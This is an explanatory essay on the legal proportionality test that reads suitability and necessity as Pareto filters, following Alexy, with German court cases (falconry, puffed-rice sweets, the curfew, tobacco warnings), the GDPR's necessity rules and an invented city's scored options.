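# Suitability and necessity as Pareto filters before the weighing of values

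## The proportionality test and the idea of Pareto dominance

Courts use the proportionality test to decide whether a state may limit a constitutional right. They ask, in order, whether the state pursues a legitimate aim, whether the measure contributes anything to that aim (suitability), whether a milder measure would have served the aim equally well (necessity), and whether the gain to the aim justifies the loss to the right (balancing). The test comes from German law. According to *Proportionality Balancing and Global Constitutionalism* (Stone Sweet and Mathews, 2008), virtually every effective system of constitutional justice had adopted the test's main tenets by the end of the 1990s, with the United States as a partial exception.

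The legal philosopher Robert Alexy holds that suitability and necessity differ in kind from balancing. He reads them as tests of Pareto-optimality, an idea from economics. An arrangement is Pareto-optimal when nobody can improve it in one respect without making it worse in another. A measure that fails either test imposes some loss on the right without any gain for the aim, so on this reading a court can reject it without weighing the right against the aim.

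### What it means to limit a right

A right's scope is the range of conduct or interests it covers. A law that keeps people indoors at night limits the right to personal liberty because it restricts conduct within that right's scope. The law violates the right only if the state cannot justify the limit. In *The nature and function of proportionality*, the Israeli jurist Aharon Barak (2012) treats this distinction between scope and justification as fundamental to the modern understanding of human rights. Barak (2012) also explains in *Limitation of constitutional rights* that limiting a right, unlike amending it, leaves the constitution unchanged.

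Courts can avoid the question of justification by defining the scope of a right narrowly. Stone Sweet and Mathews cite a 2001 Canadian case in which the Supreme Court held that a criminal provision on child pornography infringed the defendant's freedom of expression but was justified as a proportionate way of protecting children. A court that sorts speech into protected and unprotected kinds might have ended the case by holding that such material was never protected.

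A constitution that allows limits on rights still needs a test for them, because a literal reading of its text can protect a right too little or too much. The German Basic Law guarantees life and bodily integrity but permits interference with them on the basis of a statute. Alexy (2012), in *The Construction of Constitutional Rights*, points out that, read literally, this makes any interference lawful as long as parliament has passed a statute, so the right no longer binds the legislature. The Basic Law states no limits to the freedom of science, and a literal reading would protect medical experiments on human beings, provided that they advanced knowledge. Alexy argues that once a court cites the rights of the people in the experiment as grounds for a limit, it has to balance those rights against the freedom of science.

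Some newer legal texts state the proportionality standard explicitly. Under *Article 52* of the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union, as reproduced by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, any limit on a right must be provided for by law and respect the essence of that right. Subject to the principle of proportionality, the limit must also be necessary and "genuinely meet" an objective of general interest or the need to protect the rights of others.

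### The four questions in order

Courts word the proportionality test differently. When the UK Supreme Court upheld sanctions against Eugene Shvidler in 2025, it used four questions from a 2013 decision, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Supreme Court upholds sanctions on Eugene Shvidler and Dalston Projects* (2025). It asked whether the aim is important enough to justify interfering with a fundamental right, whether the means are rationally connected to the aim, whether the government could have used a less intrusive measure without compromising the aim, and whether it has struck a fair balance between the individual and the community. The first question already requires some evaluation, whereas German judges ask only for a legitimate purpose at that step. Stone Sweet and Mathews note that the courts of the European Union, the European Convention on Human Rights and the World Trade Organization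 normally skip the separate question about the aim. Afonso da Silva (2023), in *Balancing may be everywhere, but the proportionality test is not*, regards the omission as a minor variation.

In *Unsuccessful constitutional complaints regarding curfews and contact restrictions* (2021), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court applied all four questions of the proportionality test to a night curfew. A federal law of April 2021 required people to stay at home between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m. if the seven-day total of new coronavirus infections in their city or district exceeded 100 per 100,000 inhabitants on three consecutive days. The law made exceptions for work, emergencies and the care of children, among other things, and allowed solitary exercise outdoors until midnight.

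Parliament wanted to protect life and health and to keep the healthcare system working, and the judges readily accepted these aims as legitimate. They also checked whether parliament had sound grounds for believing the danger was real. In its order, the Federal Constitutional Court (2021) cites 5,049 COVID-19 patients in intensive care on the day the law was passed.

A measure is suitable if it could possibly achieve its objective. The judges ask whether parliament's assumptions were tenable when it acted, so a forecast that later proves wrong does not make the law unsuitable. Here parliament assumed that people could not be relied on to keep their distance, wear masks and air rooms at private gatherings in the evening, and that a curfew would reduce such gatherings from the outset.

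A measure fails the necessity test if an equally effective alternative would intrude less on the right-holder without placing greater burdens on third parties or the general public. The judges left parliament some leeway in comparing the effects of the alternatives and found that it had stayed within that leeway.

At the balancing stage, the court weighs the severity of the interference against the importance of the purpose and the probability of achieving it. The law's exemptions, its short life (it expired on 30 June 2021) and its link to local infection rates all counted in its favor. The judges added that a state may consider extensive curfews only in situations of extreme danger.

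Because suitability and necessity come first, a measure that fails either test is unconstitutional and the judge never reaches balancing. Stone Sweet and Mathews describe such a measure as "outweighed" by the right, which is odd, since the judge has not yet weighed anything. Alexy explains the result better, using the idea of dominance.

### Dominance, the frontier and the filter

Suppose two apartments have the same rent and one is closer to work. Someone who cares only about rent and distance has no reason to take the farther one, however much or little they mind commuting. If the closer apartment costs more, the choice depends on how much a shorter commute is worth to them.

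The general definitions apply to any list of options and any list of values, where a value is anything on which one can score the options, such as a right, a public aim or public money. One option *dominates* another when it is at least as good on every value and better on at least one. In symbols, if x and y are options scored on n values, x dominates y when xᵢ ≥ yᵢ for every i from 1 to n, and xⱼ > yⱼ for at least one j. The *Pareto frontier* is the set of available options that no other available option dominates, and these options are called Pareto-optimal. The *Pareto filter* removes every dominated option and leaves the frontier.

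Pareto dominance does not rank every pair of options. If one apartment is cheap but far away and another is expensive but close, neither dominates the other, and both may be on the frontier. Being on the frontier therefore does not show that an option is good. An option that gives everything to one value and nothing to the rest can be Pareto-optimal, because any change would set back the favored value. The frontier also depends on which options and values are compared. Adding an option can remove an old one from the frontier, and adding a value can bring a removed option back.

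Anyone who cares about the values on the list loses nothing by discarding dominated options. For every option that the filter removes from a finite list, the frontier contains one that is at least as good on every value and better on some. To find it, we can start from the removed option and repeatedly move to an option that dominates the current one. Because the list is finite, we eventually reach an option that nothing dominates. Dominance is transitive (if z dominates x and x dominates y, then z dominates y), so this final option also dominates the one we started from.

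### Alexy's reading

Alexy divides norms into rules and principles. A rule requires something definitively, and people either comply with it or do not. An example is the sentence in the Basic Law that abolishes the death penalty. In *Constitutional Rights and Proportionality*, Alexy defines a principle as a norm that requires something to be realized to the greatest extent possible, given the legal and factual possibilities. If freedom of movement is a principle, a state can realize it more or less fully, and must realize it as fully as circumstances and competing norms allow.

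Suitability and necessity concern the factual possibilities, and balancing concerns the legal ones. The factual possibilities depend on which measures are available and how each would affect the aim and the right. The legal possibilities depend on what other norms, chiefly the opposing principles, allow. A later defense of the theory, *Giovanni Battista Ratti's Critique of Principles Theory*, interprets "legal" as "normative".

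In Alexy's argument for suitability, the state adopts a measure M to promote a principle P1, and M restricts another principle, P2. If M has no effect on P1, then without M, P1 would be realized to the same degree and P2 to a higher degree, so the two principles together forbid M. The argument needs both principles, because P1 alone gives no reason for or against M, and P2 alone would count against any measure that restricts it, even a useful one.

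Necessity has the same structure, except that it compares the measure with an alternative instead of with no measure. If two means promote P1 about equally well and one interferes less with P2, choosing the milder one improves the position of P2 without setting back P1. Doing nothing Pareto-dominates an unsuitable measure, and the milder alternative Pareto-dominates an unnecessary one. Alexy writes that in such cases one position can be improved without detriment to the other, and loosely calls this Pareto-optimality. Strictly, a measure that allows such an improvement is not Pareto-optimal.

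When no improvement of this kind remains, one side has to lose. On Alexy's account, suitability and necessity test whether the state can spare the right without setting back the legislature's aims, while balancing decides which side bears the unavoidable loss. He understandably regards avoiding needless losses as far less problematic than balancing, which Jürgen Habermas and Bernhard Schlink call arbitrary or subjective. Alexy rejects their charge and later gave balancing an arithmetical form, the Weight Formula, but he allows in a note that even if balancing were irrational, optimization relative to the factual possibilities might survive. One can thus accept suitability and necessity as a filter and remain skeptical of balancing.

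The legal philosopher Massimo La Torre argues that because Alexy ties his standard of rationality to Pareto-optimality, principles can be reinterpreted in purely goal-directed and even economic terms. This worry seems sound when someone proposes to trade some amount of a right for some amount of something else. It applies less to the filter, which forbids only those sacrifices of the right that bring no benefit. Someone who sees rights as strict barriers to policy would forbid those too. But the filter gives the right no special standing, because a needless loss to the public aim counts against an option just as a needless loss to freedom does.

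### An invented city

A city council wants to reduce violence at night. It has eight options, including the baseline of no new measure, and scores each from 0 to 10 on how much violence it would prevent and how much freedom it would leave to residents and bar owners. Higher is better on both.

| Option | Violence prevented | Freedom kept | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: no new rule | 0 | 10 | none |
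| B: lighting and patrols | 4 | 9 | none |
| C: early closing in violent streets | 6 | 6 | none |
| D: early closing citywide | 6 | 4 | C |
| E: night curfew | 9 | 1 | none |
| F: ban on neon signs | 0 | 8 | A, B, G, H |
| G: as C, with bars of good record exempt | 5.8 | 8 | none |
| H: as G, with the same number of exemptions drawn by lot | 5 | 8 | G |

The neon ban (F) prevents no violence and restricts sign owners, so the baseline dominates it. Citywide closing (D) prevents exactly as much violence as closing in the violent streets (C) but also restricts bars in quiet districts. The lottery (H) leaves as much freedom as the exemption for well-run bars (G) but serves the aim of preventing violence less well, because it spares some troublesome bars and closes some peaceful ones.

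That leaves A, B, C, E and G. Their freedom scores fall from 10 for A to 9 for B, 8 for G, 6 for C and 1 for E, while their scores for violence prevented rise from 0 to 4, 5.8, 6 and 9 in the same order. None of the five therefore dominates another, and together they form the Pareto frontier.

The filter does not determine which of the five the council should choose. Doing nothing and a night curfew both pass, although few people would be content with either. A court would not draw up such a table, since it tests only the measure the council adopted. If the council had adopted D, the judges would need only to compare it with C to strike it down.

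Real cases seldom supply numbers like these, and no court could defend a score of 5.8. In the German curfew case, the judges accepted that nobody could entirely separate the effects of the curfew from those of other measures in force at the same time. Alexy himself thinks legal reasoning cannot work with a continuous scale between 0 and 1, and observes that constitutional law often uses only three grades (light, moderate and serious). The figures illustrate the logic of the filter, which uses very little of the information in them, because dominance depends only on which option does better on each value, not by how much. Squaring all the scores for violence prevented would leave the same five options. To reject citywide closing, a judge has to know that closing the bars in the violent streets would prevent at least as much violence and restrict fewer people, but not how much violence either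 would prevent.

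## Suitability: a measure must do better than no measure

Alexy's argument for the suitability requirement is short when written in symbols. Let m be the measure and b the baseline. For any option x, let a(x) be the degree to which x realizes the aim and r(x) the degree to which x leaves the right intact.

1. The measure does nothing for its aim, so a(m) = a(b).
2. The measure restricts the right, so r(m) < r(b).
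3. Therefore b dominates m.
4. Since the state must realize principles as far as the facts allow, and b is available, the two principles together forbid m.

Lines 1 and 2 are factual claims about a particular law, and line 3 follows from them by the definition of dominance. Only line 4 draws on Alexy's theory of principles, so a critic of the theory might reject it. Kai Möller, for example, reads "the greatest extent possible" as the correct extent, which depends on moral argument. Alexy replies that an interference with a right is correct only if something justifies it, and that there is no reason for the interference when the measure is unsuitable. So anyone who thinks a state owes people a reason for restricting their freedom can accept the prohibition in line 4, even if they do not think of rights as something to maximize.

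The argument also works when a measure sets back its own aim, so that a(m) < a(b). If a city made all its bars close at the same minute and the crowds fought in the street, the baseline would be better than the rule on both values. However, the argument needs its second line. A poster campaign that prevents no violence wastes money, so doing nothing dominates it if money counts among the values. But posters restrict nobody's rights, so a court has no reason to apply the proportionality test.

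In the invented city, the ban on neon signs (option F) fits the derivation exactly, because sign owners lose two points of freedom and nobody is any safer. Lighting and patrols (option B) would also beat the ban, but a judge does not need to know that to assess suitability.

### The falconers' shooting test

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a rule on this ground in 1980. The rule required people who wanted only a falconry license to pass the same shooting examination as people who wanted a general hunting license. According to a Bundestag paper on a reform of the hunting law, the reform also introduced the first falconry examination.

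Dieter Grimm, a former judge of the court, explains the defect in a footnote in *Proportionality in Canadian and German Constitutional Jurisprudence* (2007). He notes that falconers use a falcon to hunt other animals and do not hunt falcons with a gun. Alexy reports that the court found the shooting examination did not promote the "proper exercise of these activities as intended by the legislator". The court therefore saw no clear reason to infringe the falconers' general freedom of action under Article 2(1) of the Basic Law, and declared the rule disproportionate and unconstitutional.

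Requiring falconers to pass a shooting examination was unsuitable because it burdened them somewhat and made them no better at falconry. Reaching this result doesn't require deciding how heavy the burden was or how much the public gains from competent hunters.

The judges compared the falconry license with the same license minus the shooting test, not with having no license at all. This baseline matters because the test did serve a purpose for most applicants, who hunt with guns and ought to be able to aim. If the judges had tested the whole rule, which requires everyone who applies for any hunting license to take a shooting test, they would have had to call it suitable. The rule would then have failed at the necessity step instead, because exempting falconers would have served the aim equally well and restricted fewer people.

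Petersen (2020), in *Alexy and the “German” Model of Proportionality*, argues that Alexy's theory describes what German judges do in disputes between private individuals and when they uphold a statute, but not when they strike one down. His objection concerns Alexy's account of balancing. In the falconry case, the judges struck down a statutory rule without balancing, and their reasoning, as Alexy reports it, matches Alexy's derivation. But the rule's defect was so plain that the case is weak evidence about other decisions striking down statutes.

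### Why few laws fail

Laws rarely fail the suitability test. Alexy observes that a law will normally promote the legislature's aims to some degree, and that this is enough for suitability. Grimm agrees that a slight contribution is enough, and says that the step eliminates a small number of "runaway cases". By his account, the vast majority of German laws that fail the proportionality test fail at balancing.

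The low threshold follows from the idea of dominance. Suppose the neon ban prevents a tiny amount of violence, so that its safety score rises from 0 to 0.1 while its freedom score stays at 8. The baseline is still better for freedom, but it is now slightly worse for safety, so it no longer dominates the ban. Giving up two points of freedom for a tenth of a point of safety may well be foolish, but a judge who decides this is already balancing, because the decision depends on how much freedom and safety are worth.

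If the suitability test required a substantial contribution to the aim instead of any contribution, the judge would have to decide how much is substantial. A sensible answer depends on how severely the measure restricts the right. A small gain in safety may justify making cyclists wear a reflective strip, but not keeping them at home for months. Grimm gives a similar reason why German judges do not ask at the start how important the aim is. They treat importance as relative, so if they assessed it then, they would already be doing part of the final balancing.

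The necessity test, which comes next, limits the harm done by the low threshold. The ban that scores 0.1 and 8 passes the comparison with the baseline, but lighting and patrols are better on both values, and the two early-closing rules with exemptions (G and H) prevent far more violence and leave just as much freedom. Grimm likewise holds that a slight contribution is sufficient only if no milder means could make the same contribution. If the council had no such alternatives, the ban would go on to balancing, where a judge could say openly that it restricts freedom too much for what it achieves.

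Uncertainty also helps laws pass the suitability test. If we score options by their expected effects, the baseline does not dominate a measure with one chance in twenty of working and no chance of backfiring. German judges give the legislature further room when suitability depends on a forecast. Grimm's leading example is the Kalkar decision of 1978, on the risks of atomic power plants. Without evidence about the new technology, the judges refused to substitute their own opinions for political ones, but they required the legislature to observe how the technology developed and to amend the law if necessary.

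### Rational connection

The legal scholar Julian Rivers holds that the British rational connection test, which the judges applied in the Shvidler case, is broader than the German suitability test and allows judgments about cost. Grimm finds the difference between German suitability and the Canadian version of rational connection "merely semantic", but the two views are compatible because he is writing about Canada.

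If a city ordered every bar to install an expensive weapons scanner at the door, and the scanners prevented one stabbing in ten years, a German judge would have to call the order suitable because the scanners did some good. A judge who may consider cost at this step could instead say that the order lacks a rational connection to safety, because no sensible authority would impose such an expense for so little benefit.

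The second judge may well be right about the scanners, but she has weighed money against safety. The Pareto reading does not support her at this step, because a city without scanners is slightly more dangerous and so does not dominate a city with them. The broader test ends a hopeless case early, but a German judge can reach the same result at balancing, where both parties expect to argue about costs and benefits. Someone who accepts suitability because it involves no weighing also has a good reason to reject the broader test.

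### Benefits outside the stated aim

Suitability and dominance can give different answers when a measure does not advance its aim but benefits another value. Alexy's definition of suitability rules out a means that obstructs a principle without promoting any principle or goal "for which it has been adopted". His derivation accordingly leaves out any third value that might suffer if the state dropped the measure.

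Suppose the neon ban prevents no violence but lets the people who live above the bars sleep better. On a scale from 0 to 10, their sleep scores 3 under the baseline and 6 under the ban. If sleep is on the list of values, the baseline no longer dominates the ban, because the ban is worse for freedom but better for sleep. However, the council adopted the ban to reduce violence and never mentioned sleep.

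A court that follows Alexy's definition would strike the ban down. It would disregard the better sleep, because the council did not adopt the ban for that purpose. An optimizer (a person or a program that scores every option on every value and discards only the dominated ones) would not discard the ban after comparing it with the baseline, because the ban improves sleep. If none of the city's other options did as much for sleep, the ban would be on the Pareto frontier.

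Each approach suits its task. An optimizer is looking for a good option, so it doesn't matter why someone first proposed it. A court is reviewing someone else's decision and must judge whether the reasons for restricting people's freedom hold up. If any side benefit could make a measure suitable, hardly any measure would fail, because nearly every restriction benefits someone. Shooting ranges presumably earned fees from the falconers, and once we count those fees, a license without the shooting test does not dominate a license with it. A government could also restrict people for a bad reason and look for a respectable one after they sued.

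The drawback is that a court may annul a measure the city would do better to keep. This seems tolerable, since the council can adopt the ban again for the sake of sleep, and the judges can then consider whether sleep justifies it. Sleep would easily qualify as a legitimate aim in Germany, where, according to Grimm, an aim is legitimate unless the constitution prohibits it. The ban would also have passed the suitability test if the council had described its aim more broadly, as better nights for residents, or had named both aims at the outset, since Alexy requires only that a measure promote one of its goals.

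So a court has to know what the legislature was trying to achieve. Grimm reports that the legislative history usually contains enough information. But a judge may struggle to tell an aim from a side benefit after a last-minute compromise, particularly one that the two houses of the German parliament reach in their mediation committee and then adopt without debate.

If the baseline dominates a measure on a list of values that includes the aim, the measure cannot promote the aim, so it is unsuitable. But the baseline may not dominate an unsuitable measure if the measure promotes another value on the list, one that the legislature did not have in mind.

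### The baseline as an alternative

In the same symbols, a measure m fails the necessity test if some available alternative x has a(x) ≥ a(m) and r(x) > r(m). Suppose x is the baseline b, in which no measure is taken. Then r(b) > r(m), because m restricts the right, so m fails the test if a(b) ≥ a(m), that is, if it achieves no more than doing nothing. Such a measure is unsuitable. Suitability is thus the necessity test with the baseline as the only alternative, and judges who always counted doing nothing among the alternatives would not need a separate suitability test.

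There are practical reasons for keeping the suitability test. Grimm notes that in Germany the party who challenges a law usually provides the information about less intrusive means. Nobody has to propose doing nothing, because that alternative is always available. Grimm also says that finding a milder means is usually easy, but finding out whether it would work as well is much harder. When the alternative is doing nothing, the judge only has to ask whether the measure has any effect, not how well an untried policy would work. The legislature's response can also differ, since it can replace an unnecessary law with the milder alternative but can simply drop an unsuitable one, such as the falconers' shooting test.

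Side benefits, too, make it harder to equate the two tests. The version of necessity in the curfew decision also protects third parties from greater burdens, so the people living above the bars can object that they would lose sleep if the neon ban were dropped. One can dispute whether losing a benefit counts as bearing a greater burden. If it does, the baseline does not qualify as a milder alternative, and the neon ban, though unsuitable, could still pass the necessity test.

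## Necessity: no equally effective measure may be milder

Doing nothing is only one of the things a state could do instead of the measure it adopted. At the necessity step, judges compare the measure with the other options and ask whether one of them would serve the aim as well and restrict the right less. In the symbols used for suitability, where a(x) scores an option on the aim and r(x) scores it on the right, the condition is:

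*A measure m is necessary if and only if no available option x has both a(x) ≥ a(m) and r(x) > r(m).*

The sign ≥ covers alternatives that serve the aim better than m as well as those that serve it equally well. Courts usually speak only of "equally effective" means, but it would be strange to uphold a measure when a milder alternative would serve the aim even better. The sign > means that the alternative has to be strictly milder.

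Citywide early closing (option D in the invented city) fails this condition, because closing bars only in the violent streets (C) prevents as much violence (6 points) and leaves 6 points of freedom instead of 4. Alexy derives this result, as he does for suitability, from the two principles together, since replacing D with C protects the right better without setting back the aim.

Alexy states the condition more loosely than the formula does. He requires only that the two means be "broadly speaking, equally suitable", and adds in a note that the choice between them must not affect any third principle.

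### Puffed-rice rabbits

Alexy's example is a case about Easter rabbits and Santa Clauses that Germany's Federal Constitutional Court decided in January 1980. A rule of June 1975 prohibited the sale of foods that looked, tasted or smelled enough like chocolate that buyers might confuse them. Mr. O.'s company made Easter and Christmas sweets from chocolate-coated puffed rice. According to Quimbee's *Chocolate Candy Case*, an association that fought unfair competition sought an injunction against him and his company. After a federal court upheld the ban, he complained that it violated Article 12(1) of the Basic Law, which protects the freedom to pursue an occupation.

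The judges agreed with him. They held that a duty to label the sweets would protect consumers "in an equally effective but less incisive way", so the ban was unnecessary and therefore unconstitutional. They didn't have to decide how much a confectioner's freedom matters compared with a shopper's disappointment. A manufacturer who has to print a label is clearly freer than one who may not sell his product at all, so the decision rests on the claim that labels work as well as a ban.

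David Bilchitz (2014), in *Necessity and proportionality*, doubts that the label protects consumers as well as the ban. A ban prevents the confusion entirely, whereas consumers often do not read labels, and some read less well than others. If he is right, the ban scores slightly higher for consumer protection, so the label does not dominate it. The judges could still have struck the ban down at the balancing stage, since keeping a harmless product off the market is a severe way to spare some inattentive shoppers a mistake, but they would then have been weighing one value against another. Alexy accepts approximate equality here, writing that the label satisfies consumer protection "broadly equally well". The case clearly illustrates the form of the argument but is weaker evidence that judges can apply necessity without weighing.

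### One measure under review

An optimizer who applies the Pareto filter compares all the options with one another, which means checking 28 pairs for the city's eight options. A court makes far fewer comparisons because, as Afonso da Silva points out, every stage of the proportionality test presupposes a state measure that someone has asked the court to review. One comparison can be enough to strike that measure down. To uphold it, the judges would in principle have to compare it with all seven other options, but in practice they mostly consider the alternatives that the parties propose.

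A court does not identify the Pareto frontier even when it strikes down a law. The judges in the puffed-rice case did not ask whether a small label would have protected consumers as well as a large one, since no labeling duty was under review. If parliament had imposed such a duty, a manufacturer could have challenged it. A dominated law also stays in force if nobody challenges it.

### The lottery that passes

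The necessity test also differs from the Pareto filter in that it does not exclude a measure when another is equally mild but more effective. The exemptions drawn by lot (H) and those for bars with a good record (G) both leave 8 points of freedom, but H prevents 5 points of violence and G prevents 5.8, so G dominates H. H still passes the necessity test because the only milder measures, the baseline and the lighting and patrols, prevent less violence (0 and 4 points).

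An option x can dominate a measure m by serving the aim at least as well and being milder, or by serving the aim better and being equally mild. The necessity test covers only the first case. Every measure that fails it is dominated, but a dominated measure passes if all the options that dominate it restrict the right exactly as much. A court that reviewed every measure in the invented city would strike down the neon ban and citywide closing as unnecessary, but not the lottery. The Pareto filter removes all three.

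Two measures will often restrict a right to the same degree on the three-grade scale that Alexy finds in constitutional law, though such ties would be rare if the scores had decimals. Two measures that both interfere moderately with a right would count as equally mild, even if one of them protected the public far better.

Alexy's theory does not explain why the test works in one direction only. Replacing H with G serves the aim better without restricting the right any further, so by his own reasoning the two principles together forbid H, just as they forbid D. A better explanation is that the test exists to protect people whose rights the state has restricted. Bar owners as a group lose nothing when the council chooses H over G; the people who lose from the lottery are those who get hurt at night. A well-run bar that lost the draw might complain of unequal treatment, but that complaint is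 about who bears the burden.

Another explanation is that the legislature is free to choose its aims. If the council may decide to do nothing about violence, it may presumably also decide to prevent 5 points of it when it could have prevented 5.8 with the same restriction of freedom. The choice is foolish, but nobody has a right to a better one. This reasoning fails when the aim is itself to protect a right, as it is here, because violence threatens life and bodily integrity, which the Basic Law guarantees.

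German constitutional law addresses such cases with the ban on insufficient protection (*Untermaßverbot*). Under it, the state can violate a right by doing too little to protect it, a question that arises mainly when rights conflict. But the ban only sets a minimum, so a judge who applies it asks whether people have enough protection, not whether they could have more without further limits on anyone's freedom. If 4.5 points of violence prevented were enough, the lottery would pass, although the Pareto filter removes it. If the minimum were 5.5, the lottery would fail, but so would lighting and patrols, which are on the Pareto frontier. Judges could close the gap exactly by adopting a mirror image of the necessity test, under which no available option may serve the aim better while restricting the right no more.

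### Is the test too strict?

In a 1979 election case, Justice Harry Blackmun of the US Supreme Court remarked that any judge with some imagination could think of a slightly milder alternative to nearly any law, and so find a reason to vote against it. Bilchitz, who quotes him, thinks that under a strict necessity test courts would strike down most limits on rights, including some that the balance of reasons justifies. The test would also shift policy decisions from legislatures to courts, which may be less competent to make them.

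Bilchitz's example is the German Federal Constitutional Court's *Warnhinweise für Tabakerzeugnisse* (1997), in which tobacco companies challenged their duty to print health warnings on packs. The judges held that the warnings were suitable and necessary, and then that the duty was reasonable. Alexy calls the burden on the companies minor and the result obvious. Bilchitz replies that the warnings might fail a strict necessity test. The state could have required manufacturers to contribute to public education or a major advertising campaign, which in his view would probably do more for public health and restrict the companies less. Even if packs must carry a warning, one can always ask whether a smaller warning would be enough.

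The smaller warning is a poor example, because if fewer smokers notice it, it is less effective as well as milder and so does not dominate the larger one. Blackmun is right that it is easy to think of a milder measure, but it is much harder to think of one that gives up none of the benefit.

The advertising campaign is a better example, provided that it really would do more for health and that a compulsory payment restricts companies less than a compulsory warning. But the state could keep the warnings by also running the campaign. The combination would presumably do more for health than the campaign alone, so the campaign alone would not dominate it. The state would then have to defend the combination at the balancing stage. In this example, the warnings fail a strict test only as long as the state has not adopted a policy that is both milder and more effective, which seems reasonable.

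The objection has more force when nobody can measure small differences in effect. If a warning covers 30 percent of the pack, a judge may be unable to show that one covering 29 percent would be less effective. If she treats them as equally effective, she can strike down the larger one even though the smaller one is barely less restrictive.

Alexy replies that the test does not push the legislature to a single best point. A legislature that still wants to pursue its goal may use the milder means, an equally mild one or an even milder one, so the test is "simply a ban on unnecessary sacrifices of constitutional rights". Bilchitz answers that this only confirms how strict the test is. The court can strike down a law if any equally effective and less restrictive alternative exists, and the replacement will also fail unless it is the mildest possible.

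The invented city shows how far each of them is right. Suppose a court strikes down citywide closing, and the council still wants to prevent at least 6 points of violence. It must then choose C, which closes only the bars in the violent streets, because the only other option that prevents as much violence is the night curfew, which leaves far less freedom. Bilchitz is right that C would fail too if somebody later found a milder way to prevent 6 points. But the council could also settle for 4 or 5.8 points, or raise its target to 9 and adopt the curfew, and still pass the necessity test. The test determines which means the council may use for a given degree of protection, but not how much protection it should provide. It therefore takes away less democratic discretion than Bilchitz suggests.

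Some judges soften the test to spare reasonable laws. According to Bilchitz, Justice Goldberg of the Israeli Supreme Court required whoever challenges a law to show a specific, clear alternative that fulfills the purpose and infringes the right significantly less. In symbols, r(x) must exceed r(m) by some margin δ, so a law survives if the alternative is only trivially milder. This answers Blackmun's worry well, because passing a new law takes time and may leave people unprotected in the meantime, so changing the law for a tiny gain in freedom usually has drawbacks. Bilchitz criticizes Goldberg's approach because it presumes that laws are constitutional, whereas he thinks the state should have to justify its restrictions. But a court could require the margin and still place the burden of proof on the state.

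German judges often defer to the legislature instead. In their 1994 cannabis decision, they allowed it some discretion in judging whether a means is necessary. They said that how closely they review its judgment depends on the subject, how clear a view they can form and the interests at stake. Bilchitz thinks it makes no sense to defer to the body whose measure is being challenged. He would rather revise the standard so that it openly includes some balancing.

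### Less intrusive or least intrusive

In *Clarifying the Necessity Requirement in Proportionality Testing* (2025), Anja Dekhuijzen and Paul De Hert discuss whether necessity requires less intrusive or least intrusive means. Courts use both expressions. The German judges in the cannabis decision asked whether the legislature could have chosen an equally effective means that infringed rights less or not at all. The Canadian Supreme Court asks whether the law impairs the right "as little as possible", and the Israeli Supreme Court requires the least injurious means. Barak (2012), in *Necessity*, calls the requirement "the less restrictive means" and then says that the legislator must choose the means that least limits the right.

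For a given list of equally effective options, requiring a measure m to be the least intrusive is the same as requiring that no option be less intrusive than m, if ties count as least intrusive.

The choice does matter if "least" comes without the condition of equal effectiveness. Barak speaks of all the means that may advance the law's purpose. Taken literally, this would force the city to adopt lighting and patrols (B), since every other measure that prevents any violence leaves less freedom. A council could then never choose more protection if it meant less freedom, however bad the violence was. Barak does not intend this, since elsewhere, in a passage Bilchitz quotes, he requires the alternative to fulfill the purpose to the same degree. But the shorter formula is easy to misread, and the German wording avoids the problem by mentioning effectiveness.

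"Less" and "least" also suggest different amounts of work. Someone who challenges a measure needs only one less intrusive alternative that works, while someone who claims that a measure is the least intrusive must have considered all the alternatives. "Less" therefore suits a court reviewing a measure, and "least" suits the people who design one. The necessity toolkit from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in EU institutions, includes a step for choosing the option that is "effective and least intrusive".

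EU data protection law uses both versions. According to *New publication by Paul De Hert and Anja Dekhuijzen*, a summary by their Brussels research group, LSTS, "less intrusive" applies when an organization processes personal data for its legitimate interests under Article 6(1)(f) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). "Least intrusive" applies to data minimization under Article 5(1)(c), the rule that an organization may process only the data its purpose requires.

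In January 2025, the EU's Court of Justice applied Article 6(1)(f) in a case about the French railway company SNCF, which required customers buying tickets online to identify themselves as "Monsieur" or "Madame". As Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 9 January 2025, C-394/23, Mousse* reports, the court held that such processing is necessary only if the company cannot reasonably achieve its interest by less intrusive means. A greeting without a title is an obvious alternative. The word "reasonably" seems to loosen the condition a(x) ≥ a(m), since a company that could pursue its interest nearly as well without the data might have to do so.

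Minimization applies the same comparison repeatedly. If SNCF collected a title, a date of birth and a telephone number, and needed none of them to sell a ticket, dropping any one would make the processing less intrusive without hindering the sale, and dropping all three would make it least intrusive. The two articles of the GDPR therefore need not conflict, but minimization requires an organization to keep looking for improvements until none remain, whereas a court reviewing a measure can stop once it finds one.

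### Milder means as one factor among several

In *Mouvement Raëlien Suisse v. Switzerland* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights held that authorities must choose the means that cause "the least possible prejudice to the rights in question", according to Strasbourg Observers (2018), a blog about the court. But an earlier post, Strasbourg Observers (2013), reports that the judges rarely apply necessity as a separate test. They have generally treated the existence of a less intrusive measure as one factor in the balancing.

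This practice can produce a mistake that a separate necessity test prevents. Suppose a judge weighs citywide closing against the freedom of bar owners and counts the milder rule for the violent streets as one consideration in the owners' favor. If violence in the city is bad enough, she may decide that safety outweighs everything on the other side and uphold the citywide rule. But the importance of safety is no reason to prefer the citywide rule, because the milder rule prevents just as much violence. A judge who tests necessity separately will see this before she considers how important safety is.

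However, a judge who treats milder means as a factor can give some weight to a slightly less effective alternative, which a judge applying the strict condition must ignore until the balancing stage.

In *Standing in the Shadows of Balancing* (2022), Afonso da Silva rejects the idea that balancing is all that matters in the proportionality test, and insists that suitability and necessity are separate steps. The puffed-rice decision supports him, since the judges struck down the ban without saying whether consumer protection matters more than the freedom to pursue an occupation.

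It is less clear how often necessity alone settles a case. Alexy considers it far more important in practice than suitability, and Bilchitz reports that it has become more important in Canada, but Grimm says that most German laws that fail the proportionality test fail at balancing. The tobacco companies lost on necessity and then, as a separate question, on balancing. The night curfew in the invented city passes the necessity test because no milder option prevents as much violence, yet it leaves residents and bar owners only 1 point of freedom out of 10.

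## Alternatives that are slightly less effective but much milder

In the invented city, closing all the bars in the violent streets (C) prevents 6 points of violence and leaves 6 points of freedom. Exempting the bars with a good record (G) prevents 5.8 points and leaves 8. Most people would choose G, because it gives up very little safety for much more freedom. But C passes the strict necessity test, because neither G nor any other milder option prevents as much violence.

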